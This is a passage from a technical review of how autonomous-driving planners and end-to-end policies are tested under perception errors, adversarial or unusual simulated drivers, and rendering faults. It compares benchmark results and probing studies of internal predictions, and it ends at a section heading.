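Nascimento and colleagues ran a much larger test, simulating 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. The ego vehicle had to cross a one-way street on which five cars had the right of way. In about half of the runs, the researchers added one of six kinds of error to the information reaching the controller. The table compares the odds of a collision with and without an added error, where the odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

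| Error added | Collision odds relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Rotated view | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

Effects varied widely around the average for each kind of error. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, whereas rotating it to the left had no detectable effect at any angle, probably because traffic came only from the left. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no detectable effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Deleting or duplicating the first of the five cars raised the odds to six times the baseline, while doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter. The ranking in the table may therefore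 not hold at another intersection, or even at the same one with the cars spaced differently.

The comparison of intermittent and permanent errors is more informative because both kinds corrupted the same share of driving time, averaged over many runs. An intermittent error had a fixed chance of appearing in each control cycle of about 15 milliseconds. A permanent error had the same chance of appearing at the start of a run, and if it did, it lasted until the end. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86.

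Even the figure of 3.86 understates the danger of a permanent error once it occurs. The chance of a permanent error ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so more than four-fifths of the runs in the permanent group contained no error. If those runs had the baseline collision rate, which works out at about 1.3%, about one in five of the runs with an error must have ended in a collision.

The study's other main result, that permanent errors reduced the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car by 1.73 m on average, from 8.62 m, is harder to accept. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 m, which is more than the original distance, so something else must have differed between the two groups of runs. The collision figures look sounder, because the odds of a collision were no higher than the baseline when the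 chance of an error was 1% or 5%, and rose to 8.53 times the baseline when it was 50%.

The controller in these tests used fixed rules to look for a gap in traffic. A learned policy might cope better, for example by slowing down when a car flickers in and out of view, or it might cope worse if this never happened during its training.

False detections may sometimes matter more than missed objects. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave two published planners the output of a detector running in different modes and examined 1,440 moments from recorded drives. For PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, the choice of mode changed a measure of safety at only 45 of those moments. When the researchers removed false detections, so that the modes could differ only in the real objects they missed, the number fell to six, which means false detections caused most of the effect on this planner.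 The test was open-loop, so it could not show small differences adding up over a drive, but the result is consistent with Kaul and colleagues' finding that most perception errors are not critical.

### Learned policies under noise

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) describes an early test of a policy trained to choose once a second between changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. The researchers added errors of up to 5% or 10% of the distance to each surrounding car. The vehicle had no collisions at either error level, whether the simulated drivers were perfect or imperfect. With perfect drivers, its average speed fell only from 19.87 to 19.65 m/s at the higher level.

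The policy achieved this with hand-written safety rules in place, which overrode it when the vehicle got too close to the car ahead for its speed or when a faster car was approaching from behind in the target lane. Without these rules, the policy crashed in 2% to 4% of runs even with perfect measurements. The paper reports no test with noise but without the rules, so it is unclear whether the network tolerated the errors or the rules made up for them. Each combination of noise level and driver type had only 100 one-minute runs, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

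The setting was also easy. The road was straight, with three lanes and no junctions, cyclists or pedestrians, and the researchers assumed that no vehicle would stop suddenly. Every car within range was visible. The errors were proportional to distance, so they were largest for distant cars, where they mattered least. A car 100 m ahead could appear 10 m out of place, while one 10 m ahead was wrong by at most 1 m. The result shows that a learned policy with rules around it could handle this kind of noise on a simple highway, but it provides no evidence about whether such a policy could read an oncoming driver's intentions at an intersection.

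*REINS* (2026) found that perception noise clearly worsened performance on a simulated highway. It compared the REINS planner, which checks each action by simulating several steps ahead, with a learned planner called Plan-R1. The noise added to each measured quantity was a percentage of that quantity's normal variation.

| Planner | Collisions without noise | With 5% noise | With 10% noise | With 5% of frames missing |
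|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS | 5.67% | 6.51% | 8.14% | 6.88% |
| Plan-R1 | 12.83% | 15.42% | 19.87% | 16.50% |

The strongest noise raised Plan-R1's collision rate by 7 percentage points (a 55% increase) and that of REINS by 2.5 points (44%). The relative increases are closer than the absolute ones, so much of the advantage of REINS existed before any noise was added. The test did not include hidden objects, swapped tracks or map errors, and its noise was random and centered on zero, which is the kind of error that averages out most easily.

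The best evidence comparing independent and lasting disturbances across several learned planners comes from noise in the vehicle's controls rather than its perception. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the acceleration and steering commands of five planners on nuPlan. Independent noise changed at random at every step, while correlated noise drifted, with each disturbance fading over about half a second. The table gives driving scores out of 100 at the strongest noise setting, with the other road users replaying their recorded paths.

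| Planner | Method | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

Both kinds of noise used the same setting σ, but the correlated noise was only about half as large as the independent noise. Its typical size at any moment is σ/√(2θ), where θ is the rate at which it fades, here 2 per second, which gives σ/2. All five planners still scored lower under the correlated noise. The difference is clear for PlanTF but less certain for Diffusion Planner, whose scores varied by more than 7 points between repetitions.

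Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL held up because reinforcement learning made it try random actions in training and recover from the results. This is plausible, but CaRL was the only planner in the test trained with reinforcement learning, and it also differed from the others in its reward and training simulations. It also may not cope as well with perception errors. A vehicle pushed off course can detect this and steer back, but if it mistakes a crossing car for a yielding one, it has no sign of the error until the car fails to slow down.

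Passing uncertainty on to the predictor may help where perception noise can't be removed. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared two learned predictors, one of which, HAICU, accounts for uncertainty about an object's class. With eight-second forecasts, the planner's closed-loop score on nuPlan was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with the other predictor. With three-second forecasts, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64, a gap within the margin of error. HAICU's forecasts were further from the recorded paths at both lengths, so open-loop displacement error would have favoured the predictor with the lower closed-loop scores. In Tempe, a predictor that received all the possible classes would at least not have had to start again each time the label changed.

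### Searching for errors that cause a crash

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures, so some researchers search for them deliberately. Sadeghi and colleagues looked for adversarial perception errors, which barely lower the detector's score but make the planner break a driving rule. If such errors exist, a high perception score can't guarantee safe driving.

Let y be the true sequence of scenes, ŷ the perceived one, and m(ŷ, y) a perception score that equals 1 when the two are identical. Let r(τ) measure how well a drive τ keeps to a rule, where negative values are violations. If the rule is to avoid collisions, r could be based on the closest distance to another car. The search tries to find the perceived sequence with the highest perception score that still leads to r(τ) < 0. Checking every possible sequence is impossible, so the method finds examples with higher and higher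 scores without proving that any of them is the best.

The method first deletes one car at a time from the detections for the whole drive and records which deletions cause a crash. For each of those cars, it then finds the shortest period of missing detections that still causes one. Next, it makes small random changes, restoring some of the missing detections with slight errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the vehicle still crashes.

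Sadeghi and colleagues used two scores: the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their boxes, and NDS-t, which averages the NDS with a term that penalises long unbroken gaps in a track, since a tracker can usually bridge short ones. They used two planners, neither of which is a learned policy. One follows lanes using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, and the other optimises its path. Before the search, the researchers tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 samples from their error model in each scenario.

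The search still found perception errors that made the vehicle crash in all five scenarios. The table gives the results when the search was set to keep NDS-t as high as possible.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Mean position error | NDS | NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | IDM | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | IDM | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
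| Overtaking a stationary car | Optimisation | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Turning right | Optimisation | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Turning left across traffic | Optimisation | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the left turn, one missed detection combined with average errors of 12 cm in position and about 3 degrees in heading was enough to cause a failure. The errors clustered around the moments when the ego vehicle was close to the other car. Some shifted the other car's apparent position a little further each time, which misled the tracker. Simple car-following was harder to break, and the search had to remove 13% of the detections to make it fail.

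Most of the sequences that caused crashes scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores on real nuScenes scenes. That comparison somewhat overstates their quality, because the test scenarios contained only a few cars and the search left those not involved in the crash almost perfectly detected. Real nuScenes scenes can be crowded, with distant and half-hidden cars that lower the score without affecting the drive. This is also a weakness of the score, which gives the car about to hit the ego vehicle no more weight than one parked down the road.

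*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a guided search to find camera and lidar faults that make Apollo break safety rules. The search found more violations than an unguided version of the same tool did in the same scenarios.

### Whether worst-case errors would ever occur

A search for perception errors that cause crashes can find combinations so contrived that no detector would produce them. Sadeghi and colleagues checked their sequences against their own error model, which rated them as more likely than at least 95% of the real detector outputs held out for testing. This result is weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen.

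A perceived sequence with almost no errors can be more likely than any particular sequence with a typical number of errors and still be very rare. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, the single most likely result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet that result occurs only about once in 23,000 attempts. A typical series contains around ten tails, which can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. The probability of a crash is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that cause one, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate it.

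Their other evidence suggests that the dangerous sequences are isolated. When they made small random changes to the errors, most crashes soon disappeared, while the perception score stayed high for longer. None of the 100 random samples per scenario had produced a crash either, but this only shows that the probability of a crash is below about 3% per drive, and a rate of 3% would be far too high on a real road.

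The error model could also underestimate the danger because it treats errors in different frames as independent. Under that assumption, ten small errors in the same direction would occur together only by chance. In a real detector, they may share a cause, such as a badly calibrated camera, which would make them much more likely to occur together. A model in which each error depended on earlier ones might assign some of these sequences a higher probability and others a lower one.

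Importance sampling can be used to estimate the crash rate. Researchers draw errors from a distribution q that produces dangerous errors more often than the realistic distribution p does, then weight each crash by p(e)/q(e), where e is the error drawn. If q makes a certain error 1,000 times as common as it really is, a crash caused by that error counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to estimate the collision risk of an emergency braking system. The estimate depends on p being right for rare errors, which have the fewest examples in detector logs.

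The objection is therefore a good reason not to use these searches to estimate how dangerous a system is. The searches can still show that a high perception score puts no limit on driving risk, because one counterexample is enough. A developer who approves a detector on its score alone is assuming that dangerous errors are rare, and needs separate evidence that they are.

The objection is also much weaker if somebody causes the errors on purpose, because an attacker doesn't need such an error to be common. Nascimento and colleagues cite research on sending false signals to a lidar and on physical objects designed to deceive cameras and lidar together, some of it aimed at causing collisions. Deliberate errors can have the same outcome as natural ones. But the attacker must be able to produce the error reliably on a moving vehicle. The isolation that Sadeghi and colleagues found would make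 that harder, since a slightly inaccurate attempt would often have no effect.

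## Simulated driving among drivers who behave unusually

Researchers can change how other road users behave instead of corrupting what the ego vehicle knows. A real fleet might go years without meeting a particular kind of wrong-way driver, but a simulator can produce the encounter on demand and repeat it hundreds of times. Researchers write the encounter by hand, let an algorithm alter a recorded scene, or fill the road with reactive drivers of different temperaments.

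### Scripted encounters

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) adapts three encounters from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The ego vehicle meets a car standing still in its lane, an oncoming car that has drifted into its lane, or a car crossing from the side. The researchers took 14 recorded nuScenes sequences, removed the moving vehicles and put one back on course to hit the ego vehicle after about four seconds if neither changed speed or direction. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other car's position, angle and speed. A neural renderer trained on the recording produced new camera images as the ego vehicle moved.

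The table lists the collision rates for UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end system from 2023. The correction step shifts the planned path away from places where the model predicts other vehicles will be.

| Driving method | Stationary car | Oncoming car | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's plan alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, network's plan alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
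| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple braking rule using UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The oncoming car is the hardest test, because braking only reduces the force of the impact and the ego vehicle has to steer out of the way. A run without a collision scores 5 points. Any other run scores 4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ), where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the ego vehicle had done nothing. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports an average score of 2.38 with the oncoming car for the VaVAM policy, the best result at the time. That average means VaVAM crashed in at least 52% of runs, because even if every crash scored zero, at most 48% of runs could have been collision-free.

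The realism of a scripted encounter depends on its designer. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose plausible paths and limited the random changes, but this work is slow and covers few situations. They also left out pedestrians because their renderer can only move rigid objects.

CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, can run scripts that include people and animals, but its images are less realistic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic conditions and destination, but one contains a single unfamiliar element, so the difference in results measures the effect of that element. To check that the unusual routes were drivable, the researchers ran a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data, and it succeeded on 95.3% of them.

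### Recorded traffic turned against the ego vehicle

An algorithm can search for dangerous behaviour that no designer thought of. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) turns more than 70 recorded scenes into three-dimensional models that a policy can drive through, and offers over 400 scenarios at four levels of difficulty. Easy scenarios are mostly static or replay the recorded traffic. Medium ones add ordinary drivers, and hard and extreme ones add drivers who try to hit the ego vehicle.

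To steer an attacker, the software generates a set of smooth candidate paths and discards any that a car could not physically follow. It then picks the path with the lowest cost

C = minₜ ‖eₜ − aₜ‖ + λn,

where eₜ is the ego vehicle's predicted position at time t, aₜ is the attacker's position, n is the number of other vehicles the attacker would hit, and λ sets how much those collisions count. The attacker therefore aims to get as close as possible to the ego vehicle without hitting anyone else. In extreme scenarios there are more attackers, and they update their paths more often.

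This method requires the simulated driving to be physically realistic, but its cost function doesn't account for how likely a person is to drive that way or whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. Some crashes in the hard and extreme scenarios may therefore have been unavoidable for any driver.

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start from a learned traffic model that builds each agent's path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements derived from driving logs. They retrain it so that agents assigned the role of attacker lower the ego planner's score U, which rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Part of each attacker's reward is the amount by which its own attack lowers U. Suppose U is 20 when two attackers act together, 80 when only the second attacks, and 30 when only the first does. The first then earns a credit of 60 and the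 second a credit of 10. The method also limits the number of attackers, because a street where everyone attacks at once would be unrealistic.

The shared vocabulary keeps each short movement close to something a human driver did, but a series of ordinary movements can still form a path that no one would drive. The attackers also learn from the weaknesses of one planner, so that planner would be at a disadvantage in a comparison with others, even though Nie and colleagues describe the attacks as transferable. Their traffic model uses object positions instead of images, so these attacks test planning but not perception.

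### Drivers with different temperaments

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles, agents and new destinations to 80 nuPlan scenes. In 30 of them, the ego vehicle has to change lanes among simulated drivers who follow the car-following formula IDM. Conservative drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, whereas assertive ones react only once it has merged completely. If the merge takes three seconds and the car behind is closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 15 m before an assertive driver starts to brake. Some scenes mix the two types, so the planner has no advance information about which type each driver is.

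In another ten scenes, pedestrians step into the road as the ego vehicle approaches, at places such as bus stops where a careful driver would be ready for them.

These drivers respond to the ego vehicle, but only according to a simple rule. An IDM driver ignores cars in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge, and it never hesitates or misjudges a gap. Hallgarten and colleagues aimed for varied and reasonable traffic rather than full realism.

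All the planners received correct object positions. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that scored best, fell from 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes to 42 on interPlan. Among the learned planners, DTPP fell from 73 to 25 and GameFormer from 75 to 11. In the scenes with pedestrians, the learned planners scored between 0 and 56, while a planner that simply follows its lane using IDM scored 66.

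These falls in score don't directly measure danger, because a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. A planner that doesn't do the task can also score higher than it should. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it never reached the required lane in the 30 lane-change scenes. It still scored 62 on them because it drove smoothly and hit nothing.

### How far newer policies fall

Fail2Drive gives the cleanest comparison between ordinary and unusual scenes for recent learned policies. Two of the seven policies, Orion and SimLingo, are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model and can produce text about the scene as well as a driving plan. A route counts as a success only if the vehicle finishes it without a traffic violation.

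| Policy | Input | Success on ordinary routes | Success on unusual routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Correct object data | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

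Most of the changes involve unfamiliar objects, such as strangely parked cars or a wall across the road, so the averages reflect how policies handle novelty in general more than how they handle misread intentions. The tests with pedestrians walking along the ego vehicle's lane are more relevant. SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87% of these runs, often while its text described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Policies that can follow a slow car evidently don't always do the same behind pedestrians.

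Driving scores on these routes have since risen. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that works alongside an existing policy while it drives. Averaged over ordinary and unusual routes, the AutoMoT policy scored 74.8 out of 100 alone and 87.4 with the system. Another policy, BridgeDrive, scored 90.3 with it. The developers had extended the system to handle Fail2Drive's conditions, so they were no longer entirely new to it. On routes the developers had held back, AutoMoT's score still rose from 79.46 to 91.75.

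Bench2Drive, an older and more widely used CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of encounter, including cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. AutoMoT with the added system scored almost 98 on it. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for policies driving without such a system. UniAD succeeded on 16.4% of routes, and the vision-language-action models ORION, AutoVLA and SimLingo succeeded on 54.6%, 57.7% and 67.3%. BLUE, which lets SimLingo generate text only when text is likely to help, reached 76.2%. In a separate analysis, SimLingo's text improved its driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

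BLUE succeeded on 93.3% of the emergency-braking routes but only half of the give-way routes. BevAD, which doesn't use language, succeeded on 76.7% of the give-way routes. Most policies' give-way scores are multiples of ten, so there were probably about ten such routes, and the gap could be partly chance.

Bench2Drive is a weak test of how policies handle unfamiliar situations. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that its routes are only about 150 m long, with one critical event each, in towns from the policies' training data. Cut-ins that are rare on real roads may still be familiar to a policy trained on them in CARLA.

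*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a smaller comparison, pairing difficult scenes with matching control scenes. Before any extra training, AutoVLA got safely past the point of conflict in 59.5% of the difficult scenes, while 98.2% of the control runs had no run-ending event. These measures differ slightly, because a vehicle that waits forever avoids a run-ending event but never gets past the conflict.

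HUGSIM is a harder test for policies trained on real recordings. A policy's score is the share of the route it completes, multiplied by its safety and comfort score averaged over time. Collisions and leaving the drivable area sharply reduce the safety and comfort score. The table gives scores out of 100, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Latent-WAM++*. None of the policies had trained on HUGSIM.

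| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 24.3 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| UniAD | 48.7 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| LTF | 52.8 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 8.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 55.5 | 39.0 | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| MeanFuser | 67.1 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 11.0 |
| Latent-WAM | 72.5 | 24.0 | 12.2 | 18.1 |
| Latent-WAM++ | 68.9 | 26.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 |

Latent-WAM++ lost 55 points between the easy and extreme levels, 42 of them between easy and medium, before any driver behaved aggressively. Most of the other policies show a similar pattern. Much of the drop therefore comes from failing to cope with ordinary traffic in an unfamiliar simulator rather than with hostile drivers. The newer policies have improved a great deal on easy scenes, but none beats UniAD on hard ones.

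Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues report the highest overall HUGSIM score in these papers, 38.8, for a policy called DrivoR. They smoothed its plans before the vehicle followed them, and they don't break the score down by difficulty.

### Finding the cause of a simulated crash

A collision count doesn't show whether a policy failed to detect the other car, misread its driver's intentions or planned badly. The planners tested on interPlan had correct object positions, so failed detection didn't cause their collisions, but misread intentions or bad planning could have.

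Ljungbergh and colleagues came closest to separating errors in detection, forecasting and planning, because UniAD and VAD output all three. The main fault was in planning, both with the oncoming car and with the stationary one. When the oncoming car was 15 to 25 m away, UniAD detected it 97% of the time, and its forecast for three seconds later was right 91% of the time, but its uncorrected plan still led to a collision in 98.4% of runs. The stationary car had no motion to misread, and a rule that braked for any detected object less than two seconds ahead avoided most of the crashes.

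The cause of the crashes with the crossing car is less clear. At the same distance, UniAD detected the car 96% of the time, but its three-second forecasts were right only 63% of the time, so misprediction may have caused some of those crashes. The test was also lenient, since it counted a forecast as right if it overlapped the car's true position or came within 2 m of it. A sideways error of 2 m can be the difference between a car that stays in its lane and one that leaves it.

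PlanT 2.0 also helps separate planning faults from perception faults, because it is a learned policy that receives correct object positions. It still had the largest relative fall in performance of the seven policies on Fail2Drive, so correct perception did not protect it in unfamiliar scenes. In one scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo collided noticeably more often. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles ignore right of way. They apparently picked up this link between class and behaviour from training data, whereas engineers wrote such rules into Uber's Tempe software.

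Policies that use sensors failed on Fail2Drive in several ways. TransFuser++ sometimes failed at perception, drawing no box around a large obstacle that was plainly visible in its lidar data. It failed at planning when it detected a vehicle on a blocked road and still planned to drive at full speed. When it misjudged the orientation of oddly parked cars, it sometimes avoided them anyway, so a perception error doesn't always lead to a bad manoeuvre.

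The fix that works can also indicate why a policy failed. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds several corrective functions to existing policies. On Fail2Drive, improving the scene description mainly helped with pedestrians and animals that the policy had missed. When the road was blocked, planning a way around or waiting helped most.

None of these studies gives a policy the other agents' correct future paths. If a policy crashes even with correct positions, adding the correct paths would show whether it misread the other driver or planned badly, since only bad planning would still cause a crash. The experiment is feasible when the other car follows a script, as in NeuroNCAP. Reactive drivers have no single correct future path, because they respond to the ego vehicle. Many end-to-end policies also have no input for object positions or future paths, so engineers would have to alter them to run the test.

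Poor execution of the plan can also cause a crash. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues' smoothing method ignores other road users, so it can't prevent collisions by reading their intentions better. In AlpaSim, another simulator built from recordings, it reduced VaVAM's at-fault collisions from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes and those of a policy called DiffusionDrive from 9.3% to 5.5%. On HUGSIM, it raised VaVAM's score by 36.2 points on easy scenes but by only 1.2 on hard and 2.7 on extreme ones. Most of the overall gain on HUGSIM came from the comfort score, which rose from 14 to 97, while the no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54.

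The simulator may also cause poor results. Hallgarten and colleagues looked for difficult traffic by searching a standard set of nuPlan scenes for ones where PDM-Closed scored below 60, and found 51. In 13 of them the ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle, and in seven an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, simulated drivers did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Problems with the simulation therefore accounted for 28 of the 51 scenes. In another 13, PDM-Closed made basic mistakes such as getting stuck at a stop line, and the remaining ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging cars.

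### Drivers who do not react

Even those ten collisions may not have been the planner's fault. Six involved pedestrians who replayed their recorded movements and would walk into a vehicle that wasn't where the original one had been. The other four involved merging cars controlled by IDM, which did not react to the ego vehicle until it was in their lane.

The other cars in NeuroNCAP don't react either, so its crash counts are probably too high. If a driver crossing at 10 m/s notices the ego vehicle two seconds before impact and brakes at 3 m/s², the car covers 14 m in that time instead of 20 m, which may leave enough room for the ego vehicle to pass.

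Drivers who always give way distort results in the other direction. If a policy wrongly predicts that a car will yield, the mistake won't cause a crash when the simulated driver brakes for anything in its lane. HUGSIM's ordinary drivers yield in this way only in scenes from nuScenes, the only source with suitable maps. In other scenes they keep a constant speed, so a mistake that is harmless in a nuScenes scene can cause a crash elsewhere.

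Attackers do react to the ego vehicle, but in order to hit it. Slowing down to let such a driver pass would be sensible in real traffic, but the attacker may adjust its path in response. A benchmark of attackers therefore measures how well a policy escapes from drivers with a fixed hostile intention, and is a poor measure of how well the policy judges whether an ordinary driver will yield.

### Rendering faults as perception errors

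Rendered images can mislead a policy just as a faulty detector can. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on real and rendered images of the original nuScenes sequences. On the rendered images, UniAD's detection score was almost unchanged (0.489, down from 0.490), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The average error of their three-second plans grew slightly, from 1.16 to 1.24 m for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 m for VAD. These differences are far too small to explain collision rates above 90%.

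However, that comparison kept the virtual cameras close to where the real ones had been. In an emergency, the ego vehicle may swerve to a place from which no camera recorded the scene, and the other car may come very close. Both NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM have visible rendering faults under these conditions, so the images are worst at the moments that determine whether there is a crash. UniAD detected the oncoming car in NeuroNCAP 83% of the time when it was 5 to 15 m away, compared with 97% at 15 to 25 m. Rendering faults could explain the drop, but UniAD itself may also be weak at close range, since VAD's detection rate hardly changed.

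Distorted lane markings are a particular risk when a policy judges intentions, because they can make a car that is holding its lane look as if it is drifting out. Zhou and colleagues reduced this distortion by forcing the modelled road surface to be locally flat. In scenes from two of its four datasets, HUGSIM supplies only three forward-facing views, although UniAD and VAD were trained with six cameras. UniAD performed about as well with three views as with six, but no policy can see an attacker coming from behind in those scenes.

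## Looking inside policies for predictions of other vehicles

A policy might drive well in simulation without predicting what other vehicles will do, as long as it keeps its distance from the car ahead and the other vehicles drive safely. Crash counts can't show whether a policy predicts other vehicles' movements, and many end-to-end policies output no forecast to check, so researchers have begun to search policies' internal activations for predictions and to test whether those predictions affect the plan.

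Jeon and colleagues studied three models trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset: a policy that imitates recorded drivers, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and SMART, a published model that predicts the paths of many agents at once. The reinforcement-learning policy with the most training drove well in simulation by ordinary measures, reaching its destination 98.9% of the time and hitting another vehicle 2.3% of the time.

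### How a linear probe works

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, called activations, before it produces an output. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one particular fact from those vectors, keeping the network frozen so that only the probe learns. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio (2016). Probes later recovered the state of the board from the activations of a network that played Othello.

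Jeon and colleagues trained probes to read where a vehicle would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. They divided a 100 m square around the ego vehicle into 8 by 8 cells, each 12.5 m wide. The imitation policy represents every other vehicle by a vector h of 128 numbers. The probe has a vector of 128 weights, w_l, for each cell l. It scores a cell by multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results, then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

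p(l | h) = exp(w_l · h) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h)

Training adjusts the weights until the cell that the vehicle actually reached tends to get a high probability.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could make its own forecast from a car's position and speed. Even a linear probe can do some of this, so Jeon and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the raw inputs. The difference between the two sets' scores estimates how much the policy's own processing adds.

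A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the policy uses it, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) cautions. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) describes an alternative that trains no probe for this purpose. It passes the activations from each layer of a driving model through the model's own planner and examines the resulting path. This measures what the planner can interpret, but it can miss information that a separate probe would find.

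### What more training adds

Jeon and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall for each cell. They averaged F1 over the cells, so rare destinations count as much as common ones. The table gives the gain over the raw-input probes in percentage points.

| Policy | Training scenes | Collisions with vehicles | Gain, 1 s ahead | Gain, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 18.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
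| Imitation | 10,000 | 7.3% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

The imitation policy's collision rate and probe scores stopped improving at about the same amount of data. More surprisingly, the reinforcement-learning policy's collision rate fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, while its advantage in forecasting other vehicles 4 seconds ahead disappeared. It evidently learned to drive better without representing other vehicles' more distant futures any better. Part of the lost advantage may come from a stronger baseline, since Jeon and colleagues suggest that traffic controlled by such policies is easier to predict from raw inputs. SMART, which is trained to forecast other agents, kept its advantage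 at all four horizons.

The absolute scores for other vehicles are low. For the imitation policy, the probes' F1 stayed below 10% for other vehicles' future positions but exceeded 50% for the ego vehicle's own. Including rare cells in the average lowers the score, but forecasting one second ahead into cells 12.5 m wide should still be easy, because assuming constant speed would usually give the right cell. Either the policy keeps little precise information about other vehicles or a linear probe decodes it poorly, and the experiment doesn't show which.

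More training data did help the imitation and reinforcement-learning policies discount distant vehicles. With 100 training scenes, the probe's advantage over raw inputs depended little on how close a vehicle would be to the ego vehicle one second later. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. Among those nearby vehicles, however, the policies did not distinguish approaching vehicles from those moving away. The imitation policy's gain was also smaller for turning vehicles than for those going straight (8 points against 12 in accuracy, with 80,000 scenes), even though the ego vehicle particularly needs to anticipate turns.

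### The last second before a collision

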